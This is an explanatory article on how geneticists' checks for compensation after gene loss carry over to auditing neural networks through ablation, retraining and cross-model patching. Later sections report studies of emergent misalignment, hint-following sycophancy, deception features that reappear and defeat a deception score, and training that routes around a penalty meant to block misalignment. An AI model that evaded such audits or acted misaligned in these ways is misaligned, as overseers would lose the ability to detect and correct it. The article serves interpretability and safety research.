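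| Explanation | Morpholino given to mutants | Morpholino given to embryos with a changed binding site |
|---|---|---|
| The morpholino harms something else | Defects | Defects |
| The mutant keeps some function | Defects | No defects |
| The mutant compensates | No defects | No defects |

Neither test would fully separate the explanations if more than one applied. For example, a mutant could compensate for its missing gene and still be harmed by a toxic dose.

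Knockdown probably misled researchers about the cancer gene *MELK*. El-Brolosy and Stainier list studies in which reducing *MELK* slowed the growth of several breast cancer cell lines, which suggested that the cells depended on the gene and made it an attractive drug target. But knocking out *MELK* did not affect growth in several such cell lines. The review names a likely compensating gene for some of the other disagreements it lists, but not for this one. Without evidence of compensation, the simpler explanation is that the knockdown reagents slowed growth by affecting something other than *MELK*.

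Normal growth in knockout cells doesn't by itself show that MELK is unnecessary for growth, because the cells could have adapted to the loss. Rapidly dividing cells can also acquire further mutations that help them grow, as El-Brolosy and Stainier note for yeast. If either had happened, a drug that suddenly blocked the MELK protein might still slow the growth of a cancer that had never had to adapt. Researchers could give the knockdown reagents to cells without *MELK*. If growth still slowed, the reagents would have to be acting on something else. Researchers could also delete the entire gene, which would remove the faulty message that triggers transcriptional adaptation.

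### Double mutants and synthetic lethality

To test whether two genes can compensate for each other's loss, geneticists usually disable both. If an organism survives losing either gene alone but dies when it loses both, the combination is synthetically lethal. Rahmati and colleagues cite the *APP* family in mice, where single knockouts caused only minor problems but combined knockouts were lethal.

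The test also works when the combined loss isn't fatal. Suppose one mutation reduces a yeast strain's growth rate to 90% of normal and another reduces it to 80%. If the two effects are independent, geneticists commonly expect the double mutant to grow at 0.9 × 0.8 = 72% of the normal rate. Growth of only 20% would suggest that each gene had been making up for the loss of the other. Growth close to 72% would give no sign of this, even though the double mutant would grow more slowly than either single mutant.

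Researchers have to measure the second gene's activity in the single mutant to find out whether it was already doing enough or became more active only after the first gene was lost. Salanga and Salanga describe a study of *bag3*, a gene whose morphants have heart and muscle defects. The *bag3* mutants looked healthy and had unusually high activity in the related gene *bag2*. Knocking down *bag2* in these mutants produced the defects seen in *bag3* morphants. Blocking the decay of the faulty *bag3* messenger RNA had a similar effect, which suggests that the healthy mutants had depended on transcriptional adaptation.

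An experiment that knocks down one gene in animals with a knockout of another can suffer from the problems of both methods. El-Brolosy and Stainier list an example involving *Prnp*, the mouse gene for the prion protein, and *Sprn*. Knocking down *Sprn* in mouse embryos without *Prnp* killed them, which would suggest that the pair was synthetically lethal. But mice with knockouts of both genes survived. Either the knockdown had harmful effects of its own, or the double mutants compensated in a way that the knockdown embryos could not.

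Researchers also have to knock out more than two genes in some groups to see how much tissues depend on the group. Mice that lack one of the three *Cyclin D* genes, which help cells divide, have few defects. Knocking out two makes the third more active, and El-Brolosy and Stainier report that problems then appear only in tissues where this increase doesn't occur. Testing only pairs would therefore underestimate how much the tissues depend on the whole family.

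Testing every combination of gene deletions quickly becomes impractical. Yeast has roughly 6,000 protein-coding genes, and only about 20% are essential for growth in the laboratory, which leaves about 4,800 that it can lose one at a time. These form about 11.5 million pairs and more than 18 billion groups of three. To test larger groups, researchers usually have to choose likely candidates first, such as genes with similar sequences or genes that become more active when another is lost.

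## How far the genetic comparison holds for neural networks

Geneticists have learned to be wary of a mutant that looks healthy, because it may have adapted to the loss of the gene. The case for giving auditors of neural networks the same warning is an argument by analogy:

1. Geneticists and auditors both disable one part of a complex system and infer its function from what goes wrong.
2. In genetics, this inference can fail because other parts make up for the loss, and whether they do can depend on how the researcher disables the gene.
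3. Neural networks can also make up for the loss of a part.
4. So an auditor's conclusions may also depend on how the auditor disables a component, and the checks that geneticists use should help auditors too.

The first three statements are well supported, but they don't guarantee the fourth. The fourth also requires the two systems to compensate under similar conditions and for similar reasons, and the analogy is much weaker there.

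### Matching the interventions

Interpretability researchers often borrow terms from genetics. Wang and colleagues, for instance, call their ablations of attention heads in GPT-2 small "knockouts". The term wrongly suggests a permanent change. An ablation lasts for one run and leaves the weights unchanged, so in this respect it resembles a knockdown. But it can remove a component's entire output, as a knockout would, whereas a knockdown usually leaves some of the gene's product.

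To imitate a knockout more closely, a researcher has to remove the component and let the rest of the network learn without it.

| In genetics | Closest match in a network | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Knockdown | Ablation while the model runs | Later components can compensate within the same run |
| Gene deleted from the first cell onward | Training from scratch without the component | The network has no inherited plan of development |
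| Gene deleted later in life | Removing a component from a trained network, then training further | The researcher chooses what the network practises |

The biggest problem for the analogy is the timing of compensation. In the zebrafish experiments, permanent mutants compensated and fish with a temporary knockdown did not. The equivalent in neural networks would be compensation after retraining but not after ablation alone. But GPT-2's backup heads compensate for ablated name movers within the same forward pass, without any weight changes, so ablation can understate a component's contribution even when the network isn't retrained.

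An auditor therefore can't treat ablation as a measurement taken before compensation begins. The direct effect is closer to such a measurement, because the auditor computes it while holding later components at their intact values. Geneticists can't hold every other gene in an embryo at its normal activity. Barrett, Morcos and Macke (2018) point out in *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks* that researchers can record every unit in an artificial network, read every weight and disturb any unit precisely.

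The causes of compensation differ too. Transcriptional adaptation seems to depend largely on the breakdown of faulty messenger RNA. Transformers have no equivalent process, and their training strengthens whatever reduces errors on the training data.

### Training after removal

Lo, Cohen and Barez (2024), in *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts*, tested how quickly a network recovers from losing neurons when it is retrained. They fine-tuned three small language models to label the names of people, places and organisations in news text. They then ranked each model's neurons by how differently they responded to place names and to other words, set the weights of the top half to zero and retrained the model.

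DistilBERT, a compact model with 66 million parameters, recovered almost completely. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.937 to 0.034 after the removal. Two passes through the training data raised it to 0.915, and eight to 0.928.

The ability partly moved to earlier layers. The last layer's share of the neurons most responsive to place names fell from 22% to 9%, while the share in layer 4 of 6 rose from 14% to 20%. Neurons that took on place names tended to be ones that had already responded to related words. For example, one neuron that had responded to "Egyptian" and "Bronze" began to respond to "Damascus" as well. Lo and colleagues warn that the link between a neuron's old and new words is loose. Their ranking is also based on activity, so it doesn't show that the recovered performance depends on these neurons.

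Results for a second model, DistilGPT2, raise doubts about how the neurons were selected. Removing the place-name neurons lowered its F1 score only from 0.434 to 0.385, whereas removing the same number of random neurons lowered it from 0.443 to 0.219. The neurons that responded most selectively were apparently not the most important for the model's performance. Barrett and colleagues describe a similar result in image classifiers, where a neuron's selectivity was only weakly related to the damage from removing it. DistilGPT2 also finished retraining at 0.507, well above its original score, so at least some of the improvement probably came from extra training rather than recovery.

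Some of the removed neurons may also have become active again during retraining, since Lo and colleagues describe setting weights to zero but do not mention keeping them there.

In *Bridging Brains and Models*, Wang, Sun and colleagues (2025) tried to simulate aphasia, the loss of language after a brain injury, in OLMoE, a mixture-of-experts model. Each of its 16 layers has 64 small networks called experts, and a router sends each token to eight of them. The researchers overwrote selected experts with random weights, froze them so that the damage would last, and retrained only the others.

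One test asked the model to pick the grammatical sentence from a pair, so guessing would score 50%. Damaging about a hundred experts that mattered for this test reduced accuracy from 75.4% to 57.4%. Retraining on everyday dialogues raised it to 65.4%, recovering about 44% of the loss. On a test of sentence meaning, the correlation between the model's similarity scores and human ratings fell from 0.569 to 0.089 and recovered only to 0.210.

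Training on examples from the tests themselves had a much larger effect. The damaged models then reached 98.9% on new grammar examples and 0.619 on new meaning examples, both better than the undamaged model, which never had this training. The results show that the remaining experts could learn the tests, but are only weak evidence of how much of the old ability had survived. The damaged experts also kept adding random output to the residual stream, so the others may have recovered partly by learning to offset that noise.

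Where a lost function reappears may depend largely on whether its original components are still available. Chhabra, Zhu and Khalili (2025), in *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms*, fine-tuned GPT-2 small on the Mary-and-John sentences with wrong endings, such as "Mark gave flowers to Mark". After five passes through the data, the logit margin for the right name had fallen from 3.55 to −11.06. When they retrained the model on correct sentences, the original heads resumed their roles within a few passes. This experiment corrupted the heads without removing them, so it is more like repairing a mutation than adapting to one.

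Tracking a function through retraining is difficult. *Cyclic Ablation* (2025) alternated between fine-tuning a model and removing features related to deception, which it identified with a sparse autoencoder. This tool describes a network's activations using a long list of features, few of which are active at once. The function could return to features the experiment had already counted as removed, which made the model's deception score misleadingly low. Blocking the same feature numbers throughout also failed, because fine-tuning had changed the model's internal representations so much that the old list no longer described them. A researcher who sees a function "move" after retraining therefore needs to check that the feature labels still mean the same thing.

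### Training without a function from the start

In *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025) came closer to the equivalent of deleting a gene from the first cell onward. They studied induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy the token that followed it. Earlier researchers had suggested that these heads might drive a model's general ability to learn from examples in its prompt.

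Şahin and colleagues trained two billion-parameter models from scratch. In one, they ignored errors on every token that the model could have predicted by this kind of copying, which was 31.7% of all tokens. By the end of training, this model was 66% less accurate than the normal one at continuing repeated random sequences, and it had fewer and weaker induction heads. The drop in accuracy depended on which tokens they ignored. In a control experiment, they ignored errors on the same number of randomly chosen tokens. After 5,000 training steps, accuracy was 93.5% in the control, 93.7% with normal training, and 13.3% when they ignored the tokens that copying could predict.

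The restricted model still learned from examples. On 34 tasks that require more than copying, such as naming a country's capital after seeing other countries paired with theirs, it averaged 19.5%, against the normal model's 20.6%. On prompts whose examples did not contain the answer, it did better than the normal model, by 22.1% to 15.1%.

This result, like a healthy mutant, has two possible explanations. The tasks may never have depended on induction heads, or the restricted model may have developed a substitute. The first seems more likely, because other heads known to support such tasks still developed and still mattered when the researchers tested them. However, the experiment only approximates a gene deletion, because it removed a reason to learn copying rather than the heads themselves.

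### Sudden silencing in the brain

Neuroscientists have also found that temporary interventions can do more harm than permanent ones, but for a different reason. In *Acute off-target effects of neural circuit manipulations* (2015), Otchy, Wolff and colleagues trained rats to press a lever twice, 700 milliseconds apart. Injecting the motor cortex with a drug that silences neurons severely disrupted this skill in all five rats tested. Yet rats with much larger permanent lesions of the motor cortex performed normally when first tested 5 to 10 days after surgery. One rat that underwent both procedures performed badly under the drug but showed no deficit ten days after the lesion.

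The researchers found the same discrepancy in zebra finches. Silencing an area called Nif made the birds' songs resemble the babbling of young birds, while birds with permanent Nif lesions sang almost normally when they resumed singing two days later. Nif sends signals to HVC, which controls the timing of song. To see what happened in between, Otchy and colleagues destroyed Nif on one side of the brain while recording from HVC. In the four birds with sufficiently complete lesions, activity in HVC dropped immediately and some of the first songs were badly degraded. By the second day, the songs were back to normal and HVC's activity pattern had largely recovered.

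Relearning is unlikely to explain the recovery, because the birds hadn't sung during much of it and the rats had no practice between the lesion and the test. Otchy and colleagues argue that the sudden loss of input had disturbed HVC, which then readjusted its own activity. They call an area permissive if a behaviour needs its activity in the short term but gets no essential information from it. An instructive area supplies information or computation that isn't available elsewhere.

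Temporary silencing therefore exaggerated the role of Nif, and the lesion gave the more accurate result. In the zebrafish experiments on *egfl7*, the temporary knockdown was more accurate, because compensation in the mutants hid the gene's role. The temporary intervention did more harm in both cases, so an auditor can't tell from the disagreement alone which result is more accurate.

*Dissociating instructive from permissive roles of brain circuits* notes that an animal may recover from a lesion either because the area was never directly involved in the behavior or because another area took over. Recovery also does not mean that the old mechanism has returned. In *Recovery of a learned behavior despite partial restoration of neuronal dynamics*, permanently silencing many of the inhibitory neurons in HVC disrupted songbirds' songs for 30 to 90 days. The birds then sang almost as before, but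 some HVC activity remained abnormal.

The neurons that Yavuz found to carry a nearly constant signal resemble permissive components, and Wang and colleagues suggest that later components may rely on such constants. But a network with fixed weights never readjusts as HVC did, so repeating the same ablation on the same prompt will do the same damage each time.

### What auditors can borrow

Combining two interventions helps geneticists most when the interventions have different faults. An auditor of fine-tuning could replace a component during a run, then repeat the fine-tuning with that component frozen at its original weights. The replacement could disrupt other parts of the model, and the repeated training could cause other components to learn the behaviour. However, the two methods also share a fault that the genetic methods usually don't. A backup that compensates for a head replaced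 during a run may also compensate after retraining with that head frozen, so both tests could wrongly suggest that the head is unimportant. Repeating the training also tests whether the model could have acquired the behaviour without the component, and a model that could have done so may still rely on the component now.

Disagreement between the two interventions can still be informative. *Learning from Negative Examples* (2025) examined a model that learned unwanted behaviour from training examples that warned against it. Setting four related features to zero during a run left the behaviour at 88%, while fine-tuning the model with those features held at zero reduced it to 0%. The paper's explanation is that redundant circuits compensated during the run. But making the features two or five times stronger had no significant effect either, so they may never have controlled the behaviour, and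 the fine-tuning itself may have removed it. Fine-tuning an identical model without holding the features at zero would help distinguish these explanations.

This example also shows why the direction of a disagreement is less informative in networks than in fish. Retraining restored the lost function in Lo and colleagues' experiment but eliminated the unwanted behaviour in this example. The result depends heavily on what the new training data rewards, so an auditor always needs a control model that receives the same training without the removal.

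Geneticists check a knockdown for off-target damage by applying it to mutants that already lack the target gene. This test doesn't work for neural networks, because ablating a component that is already missing changes nothing. An ablation directly changes only the component the auditor chose, so any collateral damage comes from the replacement value. Ahmad and colleagues showed that this value can even reverse the component's signal. Auditors can look for such damage by comparing several replacement values, ablating random components from the same layers, and testing unrelated abilities.

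Auditors could also borrow Otchy and colleagues' idea of withholding practice. After removing a component, they would retrain the network only on text without examples of the behaviour. If the behaviour returned, the rest of the network had probably retained it and only needed to readjust. If it returned only after training on direct examples, the network might have learned it again. The OLMoE experiment roughly made this comparison with its general and targeted training, although everyday dialogue still gives a model plenty of practice in grammar. Text free of a behaviour can be hard to find, and training on other material might weaken the behaviour for unrelated reasons.

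The case for testing components in pairs is strong in neuroscience, genetics and neural network research. *Methods matter*, a primer on brain lesions, explains that the frontal eye field and the superior colliculus can each trigger rapid eye movements. Animals that permanently lose one of these areas have only brief difficulties, but losing both causes lasting ones. Synthetic lethality is the genetic counterpart, and *Conditional Co-Ablation* applies the same logic to neural networks, removing known heads before searching for their backups.

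Such tests are easy to run on networks, but the results depend on the scale of measurement. In the OLMoE experiment, Wang, Sun and colleagues damaged eleven of the most important grammar experts one at a time, and the accuracy losses added up to about 17 percentage points. Damaging about a hundred experts together, including these eleven, lowered accuracy by only 18 points. An auditor looking for redundancy expects a group's joint loss to exceed the sum of its members' individual losses. Here it was far smaller, probably in large part because accuracy levels off near 50% once the model is guessing. If some of these experts did back each other up, this measure could easily have hidden it.

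## Comparing components before and after fine-tuning

An auditor who has both the base model and the fine-tuned model can ablate the same head in each and compare the damage. The damage depends on both the head's role and how the rest of the network responds to the ablation. If the damage is much greater in the fine-tuned model, training may have given the head a bigger role, or it may have changed that response.

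Suppose a head adds 1.0 to the logit margin in both the base model and the fine-tuned model. When the auditor removes the head from the base model, other components restore 0.9, so the margin falls by only 0.1. In the fine-tuned model they restore only 0.2, so the margin falls by 0.8. The head's ablation score is eight times higher after fine-tuning, although the head hasn't changed.

Ablation can also miss a real change. Suppose another head adds 0.4 in the base model, where nothing compensates for it, and 1.0 in the fine-tuned model, where a newly strengthened backup restores 0.6. The ablation score is 0.4 in both models, so the auditor would conclude that the head had not changed, even though its contribution has more than doubled. If the backup restored 0.8, the head would appear to have lost half its importance.

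Let *d* be a component's direct contribution and *r* the share of it that other components restore. The ablation score is *d*(1 − *r*), and fine-tuning changes the score by

(*d*_tuned − *d*_base)(1 − *r*_tuned) + *d*_base(*r*_base − *r*_tuned)

The left-hand term comes from the change in the component, and the right-hand term comes from the change in compensation. For the unchanged head, the terms are 0 and 0.7. For the head whose contribution grew from 0.4 to 1.0 while its score stayed the same, they are 0.24 and −0.24, so they cancel.

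| What changed | Base: contribution, share restored | Base score | Fine-tuned: contribution, share restored | Fine-tuned score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the compensation | 1.0, 90% | 0.1 | 1.0, 20% | 0.8 |
| Both, with no visible effect | 0.4, 0% | 0.4 | 1.0, 60% | 0.4 |
| Both, with a misleading effect | 0.4, 0% | 0.4 | 1.0, 80% | 0.2 |

Despite this changed-backup problem, an auditor can correctly conclude that the fine-tuned model depends more on the unchanged head than the base model did. It would be a mistake, however, to infer that training altered the head. Restoring the head's original weights would change nothing. Ablating random heads as a control wouldn't reveal the mistake, because backups can be specific to particular heads.

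### Whether fine-tuning changes compensation

There is some direct evidence that compensation differs between base and fine-tuned models. In true/false experiments on four instruction-tuned models, Ahmad and colleagues weakened or reversed the signal of one or two core neurons. They repeated the experiments on the base versions, using the same statement pairs for both versions of each model. The same later directions responded in both, but they restored a smaller share of the lost margin after instruction tuning in the three models with reported figures.

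| Model | Share restored, base | Share restored, instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 11–13% | 6–9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 22–27% | 9–10% |
| Mistral-7B | 24–25% | 8–11% |

The backups were no weaker after instruction tuning. In the base model, the strongest disturbance moved one Qwen neuron linked to the word "false" from opposing the right verdict by 4.91 to supporting it by 7.15. In the instruction-tuned model, the neuron went from −5.76 to +8.74, a slightly larger swing. But that model's overall preference for the right verdict was about three times as strong, so the backups had much more to make up for. The share that a backup restores can therefore fall just because the main components have grown.

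If these shares applied to a component that contributes 1.0, its ablation score would be roughly 0.75 in the base version of Qwen and 0.9 in the instruction-tuned version. The score would rise by about a fifth even though the component had not changed. That is enough to reorder heads with similar scores, but it is much smaller than the eightfold rise in the invented example. The true difference could be larger or smaller, because the comparison covers one task and some of the disturbances went well past a full reversal of the signal. Ahmad and colleagues also selected the responding directions in the instruction-tuned models, so they may have missed others that matter more in the base models.

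Instruction tuning also seems to have strengthened some counterweights. Two neurons in Llama opposed the right verdict only weakly before tuning but clearly after it.

Narrower training can change the roles of backup heads more drastically. Chhabra and colleagues, who had corrupted GPT-2 small with wrong endings to the Mary-and-John sentences, also trained it on the correct ones. The margin for the right name rose from 3.55 to 11.56 after three passes through the data and to 26.83 after a hundred. Head 10 in layer 10, originally a backup name mover, began to behave like a main name mover, and its direct contribution rose from 0.4 to 1.8. The original name movers also grew stronger, and some heads from outside the circuit began to function similarly. After three passes, these additional heads accounted for about 2.2 of the new circuit's margin of 11.5.

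Fine-tuning strengthened both the heads that promote the right name and the negative name movers, which lower that name's logit, even though the training rewarded only the right name.

When Chhabra and colleagues ablated groups of the original heads, the margin fell much further in the fine-tuned model than in the original. Part of the reason must be that the heads' direct contributions rose. But we'd also expect a margin that has tripled to fall further, and a backup head that already contributes heavily may have less left to add when the main heads are ablated. The experiment did not measure what share of the loss other heads restored, so it doesn't show whether compensation became stronger or weaker.

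Training on wrong endings, which repeated the subject's name, instead led the name movers to promote that name and the negative heads to suppress it. Chhabra and colleagues found the negative heads' switch counterintuitive because these heads had already been lowering the logit of the name that the new training discouraged. Copy suppression, which McDougall and colleagues had found in the negative heads, offers a simple explanation. A head that suppresses whichever name the earlier layers predict will switch targets when the prediction changes, even if training doesn't change its weights.

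### Replacing components in both directions

Component replacement gets around part of the changed-backup problem. The auditor runs both models on the same input and writes a component's output from one into the other. Inserting the fine-tuned output into the base model tests whether the change is enough to produce the new behaviour there. Restoring the base output in the fine-tuned model tests whether that model relies on the change. If *m* is the measured result, such as the logit margin, then

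insertion effect = *m*(base with the fine-tuned output) − *m*(base)

reversion effect = *m*(fine-tuned) − *m*(fine-tuned with the base output)

If a component has the same weights and inputs in both models, its output is also the same, so swapping that output between the models has no effect in either direction, however much the component's backups have changed. The head whose ablation score rose from 0.1 to 0.8 would therefore score zero in both directions, provided that nothing upstream of it had changed.

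The method would also detect the head whose contribution rose from 0.4 to 1.0. Nothing compensates for this head in the base model, so inserting its new output raises the margin by the full 0.6. Reverting the head in the fine-tuned model removes 0.6 from its contribution, but if the backup responds in proportion, it restores 60% of the loss and the margin falls by only 0.24. An auditor who only reverts components would find the change but underestimate it. If compensation were stronger in the base model, insertion would underestimate the change instead.

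The two directions can disagree much more when training changes several components. The table assumes that the behaviour is absent from the base model and fully present (a value of 1) in the fine-tuned one.

| What fine-tuning created | Effect of inserting one component | Effect of reverting one component |
|---|---|---|
| One component that carries the behaviour | 1 | 1 |
| Two components, either of which is enough | 1 | 0 |
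| A main component with a dormant backup | 1 for the main one | 0 |
| Two components that must both be active | 0 | 1 |
| Two components that each supply half | 0.5 | 0.5 |

If inserting a fine-tuned component into the base model produces the new behavior, but reverting that component in the fine-tuned model doesn't remove the behavior, something else in the fine-tuned model can replace the component. The auditor can't tell from these results whether the replacement was already active or became active only after the reversion. If only reversion has an effect, the component probably depends on something else that the base model lacks.

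Most earlier studies couldn't make this comparison because they replaced activations in only one direction. Loos and Eberle point out that earlier work mostly wrote stored activations from the base model into a fine-tuned model, or moved activations within a single model. Their experiments suggest the answer may depend on the type of behaviour. For the conventions and dispositions they studied, the fine-tuned model's processing of the prompt was enough to produce the behaviour in the unmodified base model. The capabilities they studied mostly required the fine-tuned weights while the model was writing its response.

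### A better circuit for tracking objects

Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024) introduced component replacement between models, which they call cross-model activation patching, in *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*. They wanted to explain why training on arithmetic makes a model better at tracking where objects are. Their prompts describe the contents of seven boxes, with sentences such as "The apple is in Box F", and then ask what one of the boxes contains. Llama-7B answered correctly 66% of the time, compared with 14% for random guessing. Two versions fine-tuned on arithmetic, one with LoRA and one without, reached 82%.

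The researchers found 72 heads in the base model that together matched the full model's accuracy when each remaining head's output was replaced with its average. The heads work in stages. Early heads use the sentences about the boxes to compute the position of the correct object. Others pass this position to the last token, where a final group, called value fetchers, uses it to find the object and copy its name.

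The same 72 heads scored 73% and 72% in the two arithmetic models, better than the full base model but about ten points below the full fine-tuned models. When the researchers searched for circuits in those models from scratch, they found circuits of 175 heads that included nearly all of the original 72. The additional heads performed the same functions as the original ones.

They then inserted the outputs of heads from the arithmetic models into Llama-7B. Inserting the outputs of the value fetchers alone raised its accuracy to that of the fine-tuned models. Inserting those of the heads that pass on the position also improved it greatly. The base model could apparently use these outputs without further training, even though fine-tuning could have changed how the model represents information.

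This is good evidence that training improved an existing mechanism, but weaker evidence that it improved the value fetchers themselves. They come last in the chain, so their outputs include every improvement made by the earlier heads, and copying those outputs is close to copying the answer. The experiment also tested only insertion. Reverting some of the original heads might make little difference if 100 extra heads now do the same work.

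*Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (2026) reports a similar pattern for heads that represent the task a prompt asks for. Llama, Qwen and Gemma models already had such heads before instruction tuning, in largely the same places and with comparable causal effects, but fewer for most tasks. A rise in the number of heads doesn't necessarily mean that training gave more heads a new function. Researchers usually count a head once its measured effect passes a threshold, so a small increase in strength can bring many weak heads into the count.

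### Copying weights instead of outputs

The value fetchers illustrate a general limit of component replacement, which is that a head can appear to carry a change that reached it through its inputs. Sun and colleagues, whose two lists of important components for writing in capital letters barely overlapped, developed weight patching to separate the two. They copy one component's weights from the fine-tuned model into the base model and leave everything else alone. The score is

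average of [*F*(base with the component's fine-tuned weights) − *F*(base)] / [*F*(fine-tuned) − *F*(base)]

where *F* measures how closely the model's internal state matches the direction associated with following the instruction. A score of 1 means that the component's weights reproduce the whole difference on this measure. For a neuron, Sun and colleagues copy all the weights it reads and writes with. For a head, they copy only the query weights, which help determine where it attends, and the output weights, because several heads may share the others.

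The two methods found components with different roles. When Sun and colleagues ablated a few of the middle-layer heads they had found by copying outputs, the instruction-tuned model became much worse at writing in capitals, but restoring those heads in the base model recovered little of the ability. The heads seem to pass on an instruction signal that earlier components have to supply. Removing the early neurons they had found by copying weights caused more damage, and restoring them recovered much more of the ability.

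To check whether the neurons feed the heads, the researchers traced each of the top 20 heads back to the neurons that support it. In Llama-3.2-3B, averaged across six instructions, about 35% of these neurons were also on the list from weight patching. For the best-matching head, the figure was 54%.

The early neurons also had what Sun and colleagues call threshold-like collective effects. No single neuron accounted for the behaviour, but removing a fairly small set of them could make it collapse abruptly. Redundancy would produce this pattern, but so would many small, additive contributions if later heads needed a minimum amount of signal or if the test counted only complete success.

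Weight patching can also miss real changes. Suppose fine-tuning trains an early neuron to write a new signal and a later head to read it. Copying only the head's weights into the base model has no effect, because no component in the base model writes the signal. A low score therefore doesn't show that training left the head unchanged or that its new weights are unimportant.

Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Many Biases, One Circuit*, copied both weights and attention patterns between models, and the two methods gave very different results. They studied how models abandon a correct answer when the prompt hints at a wrong one, for example when the user writes "I think the answer is B." In three of the five models, they reversed between 69% and 92% of these switches by setting eight heads to the outputs they would have had without the hint. Doing the same to random sets of eight heads reversed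 at most 8%.

Although these heads clearly matter, Gupta and colleagues found that an aligned model followed hints about as often as before when they replaced the heads' query and output weights with the base model's. To check that copying weights can change this behaviour, they copied the early layers of a fine-tuned model into the base model, which then followed hints more. The heads still receive inputs from the aligned model's other layers, so training may have changed those inputs.

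They then compared successive stages of training. In 12 of 13 comparisons, hints had a stronger effect after a final stage of reinforcement learning than after the DPO stage before it. To find out where the difference came from, they swapped the attention patterns of six middle layers between the two versions of Tulu-3-8B, and did the same with OLMo-2-7B. In both models and in both directions, the swap moved the effect of hints 61% to 73% of the way to the other version's level.

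Insertion and reversion had similar effects. If the later version had acquired redundant components, insertion should have worked much better than reversion. The two effects should also have differed if compensation had become much stronger or weaker during the final stage. There is therefore little sign of a changed-backup problem, at least for this swap.

The controls, however, show that such percentages are easy to misread. In Tulu, some random sets of six layers also moved 63% to 74% of the difference. All of those sets included layer 17, which contains the main head for turning the hint into an answer. Gupta and colleagues noticed this only after seeing the results, so they ran new controls that excluded that layer, the middle layers and the layers that read the hint. In each model, each of the 20 new sets moved less than 30%. The shares for the middle layers and for the sets with layer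 17 add up to more than 100%, probably because the middle layers influence the answer partly through layer 17. The same influence would then count twice.

### Reversing emergent misalignment

Replacing components can also undo much of a model's emergent misalignment. Haseeb and Tahir used insertion to choose five heads in each of three fine-tuned Qwen models, then used reversion to test them.

The researchers started with 50 prompts, each paired with an aligned and a misaligned answer. For each model, they averaged the difference between its internal states on the two kinds of answer, which gave a direction associated with misalignment at every layer. They chose to measure at layer 23 (counting from zero) because the fine-tuned models had moved consistently in the misaligned direction there. Then they inserted each fine-tuned head from the earlier layers into the base model, one at a time,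 and measured how far the base model's state at layer 23 moved in that direction. They selected the five heads that moved it furthest. Three of the five were the same in all three models.

To test each set, the researchers restored the base outputs in the fine-tuned model while it wrote its answers.

| Training data | Misaligned answers before | After replacing the five heads | After replacing random heads | Selected minus random, in percentage points (95% interval) |
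|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% | −10.6 (−20.2 to −1.7) |
| Financial advice | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% | −42.8 (−53.9 to −31.9) |
| Extreme sports | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% | −31.5 (−44.7 to −19.7) |

In each model, replacing the selected heads reduced misalignment more than replacing any of the ten random sets. The answers also remained coherent, so incoherence doesn't explain the reduction. But the intervals are wide because there were only nine prompts, and for the medical model the advantage over random heads could be very small.

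The three shared heads also seem to function similarly in each model. When Haseeb and Tahir copied the heads' outputs from one fine-tuned model into another, the copied outputs had on average between 59% and 119% of the effect of the receiving model's own outputs. They measured the effect on the model's relative preference for a fixed misaligned answer over a fixed aligned one, and did not test the transfers on freely written answers.

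By the same preference measure, the heads seem to account for less of the change than the count of misaligned answers implies. On ten validation prompts, fine-tuning had shifted the preference toward the misaligned answer by 0.290, 0.296 and 0.290 in the medical, finance and sports models. Setting the five heads to zero reduced this shift by 0.066, 0.148 and 0.110, or about 23%, 50% and 38%. Replacing the heads' outputs with the base model's had removed about 41%, 75% and 73% of the misaligned answers. These percentages aren't strictly comparable because the prompts and interventions differ. Still, a moderate change in preference could remove a large share of the misaligned answers, because an answer counts as misaligned only if its alignment score falls below a cut-off.

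Insertion gave similar results. Putting all five fine-tuned heads into the base model at once closed about 22%, 48% and 52% of the gap between the models along the misaligned direction. Haseeb and Tahir did not generate answers from the base model with these heads in place, so we don't know whether the heads would be enough to make it misaligned.

A small exploratory experiment in 2026 achieved an even larger reversal in a version of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct trained to give bad medical advice. A search through 1,008 units, each a single head or a slice of an MLP layer, selected 17 heads. Replacing their outputs with the base model's raised the number of safe answers to 36 new medical questions from 3 to 27, compared with 30 for the base model. A similar method raised safe answers in a Llama model from 3 to 19 out of 30, compared with 24 for its base model, but only after the experimenter loosened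 a setting that had made the search reject nearly every unit.

The size of each unit's weight change did not predict which units mattered (rank correlation −0.17). The fine-tuning method apparently changed only MLP weights, yet all 17 units that mattered in the Qwen model were attention heads. If so, the heads were passing on the effects of changes made elsewhere, much like the middle-layer heads for following instructions.

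The experiment suggests that replacing heads can restore safe answers in the fine-tuned model, but it didn't test whether the 17 fine-tuned heads would make the base model less safe. The experimenter didn't insert those heads into the base model, but added a single direction, the average difference between the two models' internal states. This reduced safe answers from 14 to 9 out of 15, while a random direction of the same size reduced them to 12. One direction can't reproduce what 17 heads write on different inputs, so its weak effect is little evidence of whether the heads would be sufficient.

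The logit margin was also misleading. The added direction cut the base model's margin in favour of safe multiple-choice answers from 25.1 to −0.2, which suggested that it had installed the bad behaviour almost completely, but most of the written answers were still safe. A graded measure avoids the problems of a cut-off only if it tracks the behaviour the auditor cares about.

### When training finds another route

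Small sets of features can also be useful targets during training. In *BLOCK-EM*, Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026) tried to prevent emergent misalignment by stopping fine-tuning from strengthening particular features in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They used a sparse autoencoder to break the output of one middle layer into features, then looked for features that had changed in a misaligned version of the model. They kept those that both induced misalignment when used to steer the original model and reduced it when used to steer the misaligned model in the opposite direction.

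They then fine-tuned the original model again with an added penalty. For a feature that promotes misalignment, the penalty is

max(0, activation in the new model − activation in the original model)²

The penalty applies only when training raises the feature above its original level, so the model can still change in other ways. Across six subjects, a strong penalty reduced emergent misalignment by an average of 93%, and the models still did nearly as well on the narrow task.

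But misalignment returned with much longer fine-tuning. Ustaomeroglu and Qu present evidence consistent with the model using other features or layers to get around the penalty. Loos and Eberle report that replacing one of these models' internal states for the prompt with the base model's reduced the misalignment again, especially when done at earlier layers.

The features may therefore have been the easiest route to misalignment in a short training run, but not the only possible one. The return of misalignment doesn't show that the original misaligned model already had a backup route, though. The longer training may have built the new route, in which case ablating components in the earlier model would not have revealed it.

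### What the remaining behaviour can tell an auditor

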